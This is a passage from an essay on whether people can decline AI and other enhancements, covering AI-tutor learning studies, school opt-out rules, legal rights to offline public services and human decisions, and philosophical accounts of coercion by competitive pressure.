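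*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that teachers had set up to give hints rather than answers, and some with only their books and notes. Compared with the students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems and those with the tutor version did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor version did about as well as those who had not. So a student who refused the ordinary chatbot would have learned more, while refusing the tutor version would have made little difference to a student's exam score.

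In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic with a specially designed AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class with group work. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The comparison covered only two lessons, with a test straight after each, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would last. But even with good teaching as the alternative, a student who turned the tutor down would have learned much less.

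Evidence from adults learning a skill is closer to the Turkish result. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations generally did better than those who had it write the code.

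The Turkish and Harvard experiments both used GPT-4 in 2023. Today's models give better explanations but can also complete more homework on their own, so both the benefit and the harm could now be larger. The difference between AI that makes students think and AI that does the thinking for them seems likely to last. A student who refuses AI loses little at a school that hands out a general chatbot, but is at a real disadvantage at a school with a good AI tutor and no comparable human help.

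### Grades and AI-free assessment

A student can learn more without AI and still get a lower grade. Suppose a student who refuses AI averages 60 on both homework and the exam. If the ordinary chatbot had the same effects as it did in Turkey, a similar student who used it would get about 89 on homework and 50 on the exam. If each counts for half the grade, the chatbot user gets 69 overall and the refuser gets 60. The chatbot user gets the higher grade whenever homework counts for more than about a quarter of the total.

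Grading on a curve makes this worse, because each classmate whose homework improves can push the refuser down the ranking. Even without a curve, instructors who see more polished essays each year may come to expect that polish and mark a competent unaided essay lower than they would have in 2022. Erler imagines an extreme case in which enhancement is so common that hardly anyone can meet the standard for a degree without it. He thinks people would disagree about whether a student could reasonably be expected to refuse then, because some see a degree as close to a necessity while others would point to careers that don't need one.

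Supervised assessment removes much of this disadvantage. In an exam room without AI, the chatbot user in the example gets 50 and the refuser 60, which reflects what each has learned. The University of Sydney now divides assessment into two "lanes". One is supervised, and the university can control whether students use AI. The other consists of open assignments, for which AI is generally allowed. A student who declines AI competes on equal terms only under supervision, so their disadvantage depends heavily on how much of the grade comes from supervised work.

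Supervision also helps refusers prove that their work is their own. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven AI detectors on 91 English proficiency test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Detectors have changed since then, but a student who has never used AI still has no simple way to prove it after handing in an essay.

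Exams suit people who work quickly under pressure, and they can't test a long research project. Stanford University (2026) describes a compromise that students in one class proposed to the provost, which was to add "understanding checks" and give other written assignments less weight. This would also weaken the incentive to rely on AI. The students also suggested more in-person work and original research. Like Duke's rule, assessment without AI means that students who abstain don't have to ask for anything, but it limits AI users for only part of the course.

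### What parents can refuse

Parents of schoolchildren have clearer rights than university students, at least in some places. Florida gives parents some of the strongest rights. The state's Board of Education voted on 16 September to make school districts and charter schools add AI requirements to their internet safety policies (Kissel, 2026, *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges*). Parents will have to opt in before a child interacts directly with an AI teaching tool (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*).

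The Florida Department of Education's rule, *Internet Safety Policy*, gives districts until 1 July 2027 to comply. When schools approve an AI tool, they must tell parents in plain language what it is called and how children will interact with it. If parents do not opt in, the school must offer their child a tool without AI that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access". Where appropriate, districts must also let students demonstrate mastery without AI. The rule does not cover systems that never interact with students, such as software that predicts which children will fall behind, so parents can't use it to keep their child's records out of such systems.

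The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) makes AI the default and lets parents opt out. According to FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026), opting out of student-facing tools must carry no academic penalty, and AI cannot be the primary basis for grades, discipline or placement. K-12 Dive reports that schools must also tell families about AI every year. Florida's rule contains no explicit ban on penalties, but parents there can object to the quality of the alternative. A child who refuses AI needs both a ban on penalties and a good alternative, because a school could leave the child's marks alone and still hand over a dull worksheet while the rest of the class works with a good AI tutor.

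Chicago's policy is less detailed. Chicago Public Schools' *Guidance for Parents and Guardians* promises that schools will explain which generative AI tools they use and how to opt out, and it provides a sample form. It doesn't describe what a child who opts out will do instead.

Parents can opt out only if they know there is something to refuse. In a survey of 1,511 public school parents by the National Parents Union (2026), a campaign group, only 37% said their child's school had shared any information about its AI policy. If parents hear nothing, their child uses AI under an opt-out system but not under an opt-in one. Opt-in is therefore safer for families who would object, but children can miss out when parents who would have agreed don't return the form.

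A parent in Albuquerque, New Mexico, complained that she had learned a year late that Amira, an AI reading test, was collecting her child's biometric data without her consent (Education Week, 2026). She wants her child tested, because a test can catch learning difficulties early, but she doesn't want AI to do it. Parents in her position need another test of the same quality, since a child who is simply excused loses that benefit.

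Some districts have restricted AI for everyone. In September 2026 New York City announced a one-year pause on student use of AI through eighth grade, the year children usually turn 14. Gould (2026) reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that the pause covers about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the school system, with exceptions for assistive technology and for students learning English. High school students may make limited use of AI. Klein (2026) describes the decision in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* as part of a growing national movement to limit AI and screen time in schools. For families who object to AI, a pause has the same advantage as Duke's rule, because no child has to work on something different from the rest of the class. It is worse for families who want a good AI tutor, though those who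 can pay for one may use it at home.

### Why children are a different case

Erler argues that competent adults need no special protection from indirect coercion, but he does not extend the argument to children. An adult who refuses AI lives with the result, whereas the main effects of a parent refusing it for a nine-year-old fall on the child.

US law and medical guidance strongly support students and parents who refuse enhancement drugs. Since 2004, federal special-education law has required states to bar school staff from making a child, with or without a diagnosis, get a prescription for a controlled substance such as methylphenidate to attend school. In 2013 the American Academy of Neurology advised doctors that prescribing drugs to enhance healthy children and adolescents was not justifiable, partly because their brains are still developing and they can't fully decide for themselves.

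The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a "right to an open future", meaning that parents should not close off options the child might want as an adult. He discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. The parents had sincere religious reasons, but a child who left school at 14 would have found it harder to become a doctor.

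Feinberg's argument seems at first to count against parents who refuse AI, but it can also count against parents who accept it. Alabama will require high school students to take a computer science course that includes AI in order to graduate, and FutureEd notes that the international PISA tests will assess 15-year-olds' AI literacy for the first time in 2029. A teenager who has never used AI may start university or a first job behind everyone else. But a child who gets answers from a chatbot may never learn to write an argument or solve an equation unaided, which would also close options. The Turkish experiment suggests that this risk is real, at least with tools that give answers.

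One of the two losses is probably harder to repair than the other. An 18-year-old who has avoided AI can learn to use an assistant fairly quickly, particularly as the tools get easier to use, but one who can't write well without AI faces years of catching up. That favours caution with young children, as in New York, and requiring a comparable alternative for children who opt out, as Florida does, rather than leaving them with nothing. The case for a parental veto gets weaker as children grow older and can form their own views. A 16-year-old can reasonably object to a parent forbidding an AI tutor the student wants, and just as reasonably to a parent consenting to AI the student doesn't want. Florida's rule gives the decision to the parents in both cases.

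The parents' right to refuse no longer helps once the student enrols at university. A Florida student whose parents kept AI out of every lesson could start at Purdue a few months later and have to take an AI course to graduate. Adults are better able to judge for themselves, which is a reason to respect their refusal at least as much as a parent's, but in American education the formal right to refuse AI belongs mostly to parents.

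## Can people deal with public services without AI or the internet?

People who dislike an employer's AI rule can look for another job, and students can sometimes pick another course, but nobody can choose a different tax office. If a government makes a website or chatbot the only way to claim a benefit or renew a permit, people who refuse to use it can't get that service. Over the past five years lawyers, mostly in Europe, have argued for a right not to use the internet, and courts in Belgium and France have ruled on compulsory online procedures. Those rulings help people who cannot use a website more than people who prefer not to. They also hardly address AI, which officials may use to handle requests made in person as well as online.

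### The right not to use the internet

In 2012 the legal scholars Dariusz Kloza and Paul De Hert argued for giving internet access the highest legal protection. By 2021 Kloza thought internet use had gone from an option to something close to an obligation. In *It's All About Choice* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021), he asked whether the European Convention on Human Rights could protect people who did not want to use the internet.

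The Convention does not mention the internet, so Kloza argued by analogy from cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had stopped states from forcing people to do things. In one, a lawyer had to take a religious oath or reveal that he did not share the faith before he could practise. In another, the court held that freedom of association includes the freedom not to join a trade union. Freedom of expression covers the means people use as well as what they say, and may include a right to stay silent. The court also expects states to organise trials so that the parties can participate effectively. In a dispute over fees, it held that officials' extreme insistence on formalities had denied someone an effective remedy.

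The cases on conscience and association don't apply well to online public services, since an online tax form does not make anyone profess a belief or join anything. Kloza also raises a case that counts against his argument. In 1985 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, rejected a challenge to compulsory school uniform, and a compulsory website looks more like a uniform than an oath. The cases on trials and remedies apply better, because someone who can't file an appeal online may lose the chance to appeal. But they mainly help people who struggle with the technology, as does the ban on discrimination, which helps most where a digital system shuts out older or disabled people.

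In *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025) add an argument from privacy. They argue that the Convention's right to private life, which covers personal autonomy, can include a preference for paper and face-to-face contact. A court would ask whether the state could save money or catch fraud by less intrusive means, such as keeping an offline option. This argument best suits people who choose not to use AI or the internet, because it does not depend on their being unable to. However, the right applies only if the interference is serious, and Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk accept that a minor inconvenience may not be enough.

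*The right not to use the internet* (Kloza, 2024) proposes protecting non-users by either creating a new standalone right or reinterpreting existing ones. *The Right Not to Use the Internet* (Kloza, Kużelewska and colleagues, 2025) collects work by academics and practising lawyers from across Europe, including chapters on children and on older people in France. The *Series editors' preface*, by Kużelewska and Kloza, calls non-use "a human right in the making" and suggests balancing it against other interests.

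Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk consider a separate right not to use the internet unrealistic for now. One of their reasons is that human rights are universal, while many people in Africa and Latin America have no internet access. This reason is weak because people can have a right to refuse something that nobody has offered them. Their better reason is that if existing rights already cover non-use, courts can protect people without waiting for a new treaty.

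A right not to use the internet could be a freedom, meaning that the state may not order people online or punish them for staying off. It could also be a claim that the state must keep a counter, phone line or postal address open. A government that closed every counter and left only a website would respect the freedom, but a pensioner who stayed offline could not apply for a pension. Most of the legal disputes are about the claim, which costs the state money, while the freedom costs it almost nothing.

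*The Right to Remain Offline in the Digital Transformation Era* (Dao, 2026) treats the right to remain offline as both a freedom and a guarantee of access, and finds that binding EU law contains no offline right that people can enforce in court. Dao also reports that people in Vietnam have to verify an electronic identity account even for nominally offline procedures.

The EU aims to have all key public services available online by 2030 (Kużelewska, Tomaszuk and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Citizenship and the Right Not to Use the Internet*). This target does not require governments to close their service counters. But Ożóg and Puchta (2025), in *The Right Not to Use the Internet*, observe that governments usually respond to digital exclusion with more digitalisation, such as accessible websites, rather than an offline option. Digital exclusion is a large problem. In Poland, 73.5% of the youngest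 adults surveyed had at least basic digital skills in 2024, compared with 13.7% of the oldest. Training and better websites help people who want to go online, but they don't help people who have the skills and prefer to deal with public services by letter.

### Geneva's right to an offline life

Voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva have added a right to an offline life ("le droit à une vie hors ligne") to their constitution. It is part of the new Article 21A, set out in the Grand Conseil de Genève's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022), which gives everyone a right to the protection of their digital integrity. This also includes protection against abusive data processing, security in the digital space and the right to be forgotten. Voters accepted the article on 18 June 2023 by 100,286 to 6,160, or 94%. Neuchâtel followed in November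 2024, also with more than 90% in favour, according to Swissinfo.

It is less clear what the right to an offline life requires anyone to do. Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk say the Swiss amendments mean that a government can never make its services fully digital with no alternative, but Geneva's article does not mention alternatives, counters or paper forms. The Conseil fédéral suisse, Switzerland's federal government, recommended approving the change in its *Message concernant la garantie des constitutions révisées* (2024), but interpreted the article as protecting people only against the handling of personal data by cantonal and communal authorities and by bodies that carry out public tasks for them. The canton has no power to regulate digital integrity between private parties, so the right would not help a customer whose bank closes its branches. A Geneva court might still interpret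 the article more broadly, but for now a resident who wants a paper form has a weak legal claim.

### Counters, phones and post in Brussels

The Brussels region has a more specific law, passed in early 2024, which gives residents a right to deal with public bodies online and requires those bodies to keep an alternative. Under Article 13, they must offer at least a physical counter, a telephone service and contact by post. Public bodies may substitute other measures if users get at least an equivalent service, and another clause excuses them from requirements that would be a disproportionate burden. Literacy and anti-poverty groups, a human rights league and two union federations asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul both exceptions, arguing that public bodies could use them to go fully digital.

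The regional government replied that the law covered bodies of very different sizes and that it would be unreasonable to make small ones run all three channels. It added that the exceptions could never remove every non-digital route. The Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 126/2025* (2025) rejected the challenge but made that reading binding. Any substitute must be non-digital, such as a travelling office, and must match the service people would get from each of the three channels. A disproportionate burden may excuse a public body from some duties, such as helping people with online forms, but never from providing the three channels or a non-digital equivalent.

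Lire et Ecrire, the literacy group that led the case, formally lost but welcomed the outcome as confirmation that Brussels offices are not allowed to go fully digital (Lire et Ecrire, 2025). It also wants the Belgian constitution to include a right not to use the internet. According to its campaign slides (Lire et Ecrire, 2024), Wallonia, the French-speaking region to the south, voted in November 2024 for a decree that also requires service by counter, phone and post.

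The judges based their reasoning on the needs of people who have trouble with digital tools, but Article 13 covers every user. According to the law's preparatory documents, communicating online is a right, not an obligation. So a Brussels resident who is good with computers can still use the post without giving a reason. However, public bodies do not have to offer an offline alternative for procedures that people carry out professionally, so a self-employed accountant may have to do business paperwork online.

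### Residence permits in France

In 2021 the French government decreed that foreign nationals must apply for certain residence permits through a website. Lawyers' and migrants' organisations challenged the decree before the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court. The court's *Can individuals be obliged to carry out administrative procedures online* explains that no law or constitutional principle prevents the government from making an online service compulsory, but users must keep normal access to the public service and be able to exercise their rights. How much help the state owes them depends on how complex the procedure is, how the website works and who has to use it.

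Foreign nationals can lose the right to stay in France if there is no record of their residence permit application. The court therefore required support for people who struggle with the website, and an alternative for those who still cannot use it because of its design or the way it works. The government had planned the support but not the alternative, so the court annulled the decree on that point but upheld the requirement to apply online. A further decree, in the Journal officiel (2023), added other ways to apply when the online service fails.

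According to the Tribunal administratif de Versailles, the ruling reserves the alternative to the website for applicants who have done everything required, including asking for the available help, and still find the website impossible to use. An engineer from Brazil who could complete the online form in ten minutes but objects to doing so is not entitled to a paper form. In Brussels, she would be entitled to one if the procedure were regional.

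Even people who qualify for an alternative may get a poor one. A ruling of the Tribunal administratif de Montreuil (2022) refers to a postal route for requesting appointments at the prefecture of Seine-Saint-Denis, north of Paris. The prefect stated that letters got no priority, but the postal route still counted as an alternative to the website.

### Being told it is AI, and reaching a person

People who deal with the state offline may still be affected by AI. An official at a Brussels counter may use software that summarises the file, flags it for possible fraud or recommends a decision. People who object to this might want to know when they are dealing with AI, to reach a person instead, or to have a person make the decision. A benefits office could grant any one of these without the others. It might tell people that its chatbot is a machine but give them no way to reach a person. It might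 staff its helpline with people who can only read out what the computer decided. Or it might have a caseworker carefully judge a claim that the applicant could submit only through a chatbot.

Legislators have found disclosure the easiest protection to grant. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must disclose it when a customer clearly asks. Doctors and other licensed professionals must disclose it from the start in high-risk exchanges, such as those involving medical advice. California has prohibited undisclosed bots since 2019, but only when they are used to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. Since August 2026, the EU has required companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

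People who decline AI need to know when a public service uses it, but knowing helps them little if they can't get the service another way. Under California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act (2024), a state agency that uses generative AI to communicate with people about government services or benefits must disclose this and explain how to contact a human employee. The act does not set a maximum wait for that employee.

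Spain's customer service law of December 2025 comes closer to guaranteeing human contact. Large companies and suppliers of basic services have to let customers speak to a person on request, and they have a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. But it is a consumer law, so it would not help someone dealing with a benefits office. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, would require call centres to disclose their use of AI and, on request, transfer callers to a human in the United States.

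### Having a person decide

The best-known right to a human decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A fully automated refusal of housing benefit would count, but a chatbot's wrong answer about opening hours would not. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that Article 22 in principle prohibits the decisions it covers, so people do not have to object first.

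There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide by computer alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Under the third, the legislature chooses the safeguards. The third exception matters most for public services, because the state can pass a law that allows it to make decisions this way.

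German tax offices may issue an assessment entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a designated free-text box on the return. This is a cheap and practical way to offer human judgement, since people who want it can ask for it and everyone else gets a quick automated assessment.

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an office could have a person approve whatever the computer proposes and argue that the article no longer applied. In the 2023 case, a German credit agency had calculated a score and argued that the bank that refused the loan had made the decision. The court held that the score could count as the automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement counts only if the person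 has the authority and competence to change the outcome. A benefits office would probably not satisfy Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" several hundred times a day.

Article 22, however, does not prevent officials from using an AI system's recommendation if they genuinely weigh it. People have no general right to a process without any AI.

### Paper, phone calls and human judgement in British tax

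When the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made online returns compulsory for value-added tax, several small businesses appealed. In *L H Bishop Electric Company v HMRC* (2013), a tax tribunal held that the rules breached human rights because they made no exception for people whose age, disability or remote location prevented them from filing online. HMRC had let some people file by phone, but it had not published the option, so most people who needed it could not have known about it. HMRC introduced an exemption in 2014.

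HMRC uses a similar exemption for a much bigger change. Since April 2026, self-employed people and landlords with more than £50,000 a year from those sources have had to keep digital records and report every quarter through software. The threshold will fall to £30,000 in 2027 and £20,000 in 2028. People can apply for an exemption if using the software is not reasonably practicable for them because of age, disability, location or another reason. HMRC also exempts members of religious groups whose beliefs rule out using computers. Having always filed on paper or being unfamiliar with the software is not enough to qualify. A landlord who simply dislikes the software can avoid it by paying an accountant to use it for them.

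Taxpayers outside this scheme can still send an annual return on paper, but they have to file by 31 October, three months before the online deadline.

People can phone to ask a human about their tax, but they may wait a long time. The National Audit Office reported in May 2024 that callers waited an average of nearly 23 minutes to speak to an adviser in the first eleven months of the 2023–24 financial year, up from about five minutes in 2018–19. In March 2024, HMRC, the UK tax authority, announced that it would close its self-assessment helpline for half of every year and direct callers online, but it dropped the plan a day later after protests.

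British taxpayers have a weaker claim to a human decision. In *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), a tribunal cancelled a late-filing penalty issued by a computer because the law required an officer's decision, and the judge took "officer" to mean a human being. Parliament responded in 2020 by allowing HMRC to do an officer's work by computer, and applied the change to past cases. Beyond tax, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with a looser rule. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer alone if they inform the person and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. So in most cases, someone who objects to automated decisions can get a human involved only after the computer has decided.

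For a fixed penalty, this may be good enough. A computer can check whether a tax return is late just as well as an officer can. Judgement matters when the taxpayer appeals and offers an excuse, such as a serious illness. Having a person decide from the start matters much more in a disability benefit claim, where almost everything depends on judgement.

### What a second channel costs

Serving someone offline costs more than serving them online. Socitm, an association of people who run technology in British local government, estimated in 2012 that a council spent £8.62 on a face-to-face transaction, £2.83 on a phone call and 15p on an online transaction. The figures are old, but the gap is so wide that online service is probably still cheaper.

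At Socitm's prices, a council handling a million transactions a year would spend £8.62 million if everyone came to the counter and £150,000 if everyone went online. If 5% of transactions stayed at the counter, the total would be about £574,000, nearly four times the cost of going fully online. The council would still keep 95% of the saving.

The counter would cost more than this, because rent and staffing do not fall in proportion to the number of visitors. If only a few people come in each day, each visit could cost far more than £8.62, which is the best argument against a separate counter in every small office. Sharing premises with other public bodies or sending out a travelling office would cut the cost, and the Brussels government gave both as examples of acceptable substitutes.

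A council has to pay for much of an in-person counter anyway, since some residents cannot use a website. Letting decliners use it too adds only the cost of their visits. It also means the council need not check who is unable to go online and who is unwilling, a check that can humiliate the people it is meant to help. But if the counter is open to everyone, some people who are happy with the website will use it too. A council could reasonably ask decliners to travel further or wait a little longer than online users, as long as people who have no choice are not made to do the same.

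Slower service is harder to judge. A decliner can hardly object if a paper form takes longer because someone has to type it in. But if officials deliberately leave letters until they have dealt with every online request, the delay works as a penalty. The Brussels law's preparatory documents offer a useful benchmark. Online service may become faster, but public bodies that adapt their offline service must keep it at least as good as it was before the procedure went online, including in waiting times.

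The hardest failure to spot is a service that offers a human decision but whose staff almost always accept the computer's result. Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Staff were allowed to change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software may have been right nearly every time, but researchers also heard that staff had little time to question it and worried about what their supervisors would think.

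## Is competitive pressure to enhance a form of coercion?

The engineers at Coinbase had an instruction, a deadline and a chief executive who was willing to fire them. A student who takes Adderall because she thinks her classmates do faces no such order or threat, but she may feel that she has no more choice than the engineers had. Bioethicists often call her situation indirect coercion. That is a strong term, because coercion normally involves someone who coerces, and it is not obvious who that would be here.

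### The kinds of coercion

Erler classifies pressure to enhance by where it comes from and by how bad the alternatives are.

Compulsion leaves people no way to avoid the enhancement. An employer who secretly put a stimulant in the office water supply would be compelling the staff, because they wouldn't know to switch to bottled water.

In direct coercion, someone with authority expects people to enhance themselves and penalises those who refuse. Erler imagines a job advertisement that asks for willingness to use a drug "when necessary", but a manager who only hints at this expectation is also coercing people. American military pilots who refuse amphetamines can lose the chance to fly combat missions, which may damage their careers. Accenture's rule that only regular users of its AI tools can become leaders puts the same kind of pressure on people who decline AI.

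Indirect coercion occurs when competition puts people under pressure to enhance, even though nobody requires or expects it. Suppose an accounting firm hires whoever works fastest and doesn't care how they do it. If a drug made people faster and enough applicants took it, the others would face pressure to take it too, except a few fast enough to stay ahead without it.

Direct and indirect pressure can each be conditional or unconditional. Pressure is conditional if the person has acceptable alternatives and could reasonably be expected to take one. For example, an accountant's firm might insist that she use an AI assistant, but she could move to a similar firm that doesn't. Pressure is unconditional if the alternatives are so bad that nobody could reasonably expect her to accept them, for example if her only other option were a job that didn't cover the rent. This still differs from compulsion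 because she would have a choice.

Erler notes that conditional coercion can gradually become unconditional as enhancement spreads and the alternatives disappear. Suppose the accountant can commute to 20 firms, and two of them, including her own, require AI. She can leave for one of the others. Five years later 17 require it, and the other three pay a third less because they handle fewer clients. Her own firm's rule hasn't changed, and no firm set out to trap her, but leaving has become much harder. How much harder also depends on her age and finances, since at 25 she might retrain for another profession, but at 55, with a mortgage, she probably couldn't.

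People will disagree about when an alternative stops being acceptable. Erler doesn't leave that judgment entirely to the person under pressure, because that person may be too demanding, like someone who would accept no career except supermodel, or may fail to notice that all the available jobs involve mistreatment. He also suggests that people who can't afford something can't be coerced into buying it, and that they fall behind instead.

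### Does coercion need someone who coerces?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, people use the word in everyday speech for peer pressure, the effects of upbringing and even having to take part in a capitalist economy. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. Kiener's *Coercion*, in another encyclopedia of philosophy, reports that almost all theorists think coercion must come from a person or group, not from circumstances alone.

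In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), the philosopher Scott Anderson traces most recent work on coercion to Robert Nozick, who in 1969 analysed it as pressure that one agent puts on another through threats. On Nozick's account, someone who threatens you proposes to make you worse off than some baseline if you refuse, while someone who makes you an offer proposes to make you better off. The baseline can be what would normally happen or what morality requires. A firm that tells an applicant it will hire her if she can match its fastest candidates is making an offer, because she is no worse off than before she applied if it rejects her. An employee who must match newly enhanced colleagues or lose her job faces a threat. So competitive pressure looks more like coercion for people who already have jobs than for people looking for one.

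In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson objects that Nozick and his successors focus too much on the person under pressure and too little on the one applying it. A robber with a real gun and a child with a water pistol might both make a threat and believe it will work, but only the robber can coerce anybody. For Anderson, coercion is possible only if someone has the necessary powers and intentions. Employers have power over their staff because they can dismiss them. Students who take stimulants have no such power over their rivals, and most of them want a better grade, not to influence whether their classmates take stimulants. By this test, a student under pressure to keep up with them is not being coerced.

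Some philosophers put more weight on the options a person has left. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother has sex with him. Feinberg counted this as coercion because refusing would have an unacceptable consequence, even though the millionaire didn't cause the illness. But his case still involves someone making a proposal. Michael Garnett's account comes closer to the student's situation. According to Kiener, Garnett thinks "coercion" sometimes means a wrong that one person does to another, and sometimes a situation that is bad for someone because it forces them to accept other people's dire offers. The accountant with three poorly paid alternatives might be coerced in the second sense without anyone having wronged her.

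John Stuart Mill used "coercion" more broadly still. He worried about the "moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that shutting people out of earning a living could be as effective as imprisoning them. On Mill's view, a profession that excluded everyone who refused AI would be coercing them, even if no single firm intended to.

Calling something coercion doesn't settle whether it is wrong, even where there is an obvious coercer. Kiener divides theories of coercion into those that build a moral judgement into the definition and those that don't. On the moralised view, an employer who tells someone to do their duties or be fired isn't coercing them, because the demand is legitimate. So to say that Coinbase coerced its engineers, one would have to show that the company had no right to insist on the tools. On the non-moralised view, the threat of dismissal can count as coercion whether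 or not it is fair, but so does a police officer's order to drop a gun, which most people approve of.

Competitive pressure does not seem to be coercion in the fullest sense, which would invalidate consent and excuse wrongdoing. If it were, a doctor who prescribed modafinil to a worried young lawyer would be treating her without valid consent, and a student who broke Duke's rule on study drugs could plead that her classmates had left her no choice. Hardly anyone would accept either conclusion. Garnett's idea of a bad situation fits indirect pressure better than the idea of a wrong done by a coercer. It suggests changing the situation, since there may be nobody to blame.

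Anderson's attention to power and intention still helps to identify disguised requirements. A manager might drop the rule that everyone must use the AI assistant and instead demand 40 completed accounts a month, a number chosen because nobody can reach it unaided. The manager is using their power to dismiss people as a way to make them adopt the tool, though the pressure might look indirect by Erler's definition because the new target doesn't mention AI. If the manager had set the same target because clients needed their accounts by a certain date, it would be an ordinary standard of work.

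### The worry about a "new normal"

Indirect pressure might still be wrong, or at least bad enough to justify intervention, even if it isn't strictly coercion. In "Cognition-Enhancing Drugs: Can We Say No?" (2010), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale objects to a debate that sets the liberty of people who take these drugs against other people's concern for equality, because people who refuse them have a liberty at stake too. He thinks "optional" technologies often slowly become necessities, and that market competition can quickly turn a free choice to take a mood-enhancing drug into a requirement. He also expects more employers to ask employees outright to take such drugs, for instance to get a grieving worker back to full productivity.

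Pasquale also argues that the drugs might distort judgement. He thinks people learn about the world from their emotions, so a drug that replaces grief or unease with calm misleads its users. He compares users who seek only happiness and calm with investors who assumed before 2008 that house prices could only rise. This would be a reason to avoid such a drug even if nobody else took it, but competition makes the problem worse. If one worker medicates away her doubts about a project, a colleague may still object, but if everybody in the office does so, there may be nobody left to object.

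In *Put down the smart drugs*, Vincent and Jane give an example of how a choice can become a necessity. In the late 1970s a few classical musicians began taking beta blockers, a heart medication, to stop their hands sweating and their lips trembling on stage. The Sydney pianist Simon Tedeschi has written that a significant portion of concert musicians now use them or feel pressure to. Without anyone planning it, audiences got used to steadier performances, and musicians who had managed without the drug began to wonder whether they could keep up. One pianist's account doesn't establish how common the pressure is, but it illustrates how it can arise.

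Vincent and Jane's other example is the cabin crew on the airline Jetstar, who complained that the company employing them in Bangkok increasingly expected 20-hour shifts. Nobody had asked them to take modafinil, but Vincent and Jane fear that if the drug proved safe and effective, an employer might make taking it a condition of the job instead of hiring more staff. That would be direct coercion, which Erler also opposes in most cases, so the musicians' case is the better test of whether indirect pressure is a problem.

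People usually ask whether an enhancer is safe, effective and available to everyone. Vincent and Jane think meeting these conditions would make the pressure to enhance worse, because resistance would collapse and people who refused would have to explain themselves. They therefore recommend restraint even with safe and effective enhancers. In a follow-up article, *The rise of cognitive enhancers is a mass social experiment*, Jane and Vincent (2015) complain that people who never agreed to take part now have no easy way to opt out.

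Erler doubts that voluntary restraint would work, because so many people want to do their jobs better. Recent experience with AI supports his view, since some employees use it at work even though they say they are ethically opposed to it.

### How an option can harm people who refuse it

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that a new option can hurt even people who ignore it, and David Velleman develops the point in *Against the Right to Die*. A night cashier is better off without the combination to the safe, because robbers have reason to threaten a cashier who can open it. A dinner invitation has a subtler effect. You were absent from the host's table by default before it arrived, but now you can be absent only by declining. You might sensibly accept and still wish you had never been invited.

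Velleman argues that once doctors offer patients the option of euthanasia, other people will start to see each patient's survival as a decision, and may expect the patient to defend it. Patients who depend on the goodwill of family and friends might choose death because they can't face having to justify staying alive. Velleman makes a similar point about duelling. In a society obsessed with honour, refusing a challenge brings dishonour only because accepting it is possible, so a law that removes the option also removes most people's reason to fight.

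The same thing happens, on a smaller scale, to people who decline AI. An accountant who wrote her own letters in 2021 wasn't declining anything, but now she is choosing not to use the assistant, and her manager can ask her why. The student at San Joaquin Delta College had to explain an objection that nobody would have needed a few years earlier. Dworkin also used the point against the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people need not mind having more liberty than they want, since they don't have to use it. Dworkin replied that everybody else gets the liberty too, so someone who never uses it can still have reason to object (Green 2012, *Dworkin on choice*).

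This argument identifies a real harm, but a dinner invitation isn't coercion, and the harm varies greatly in size. Velleman's patients risk losing the relationships that make their lives worth living. Someone who must explain to her manager why she doesn't use a chatbot may face only an awkward conversation, unless her job depends on the answer.

Velleman also limits his argument, saying that if he believed people had a moral right to end their lives, he wouldn't weigh these harms against it. He accepts similar harms from the right to refuse medical treatment, because people have a right not to be drugged or punctured against their will. Many people think competent adults have a right to take a safe drug or use whatever software they like, and anyone who thinks so can't use Velleman's argument to justify taking those options away. Banning AI would also deprive its users of a great deal, whereas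 society loses very little by banning duelling.

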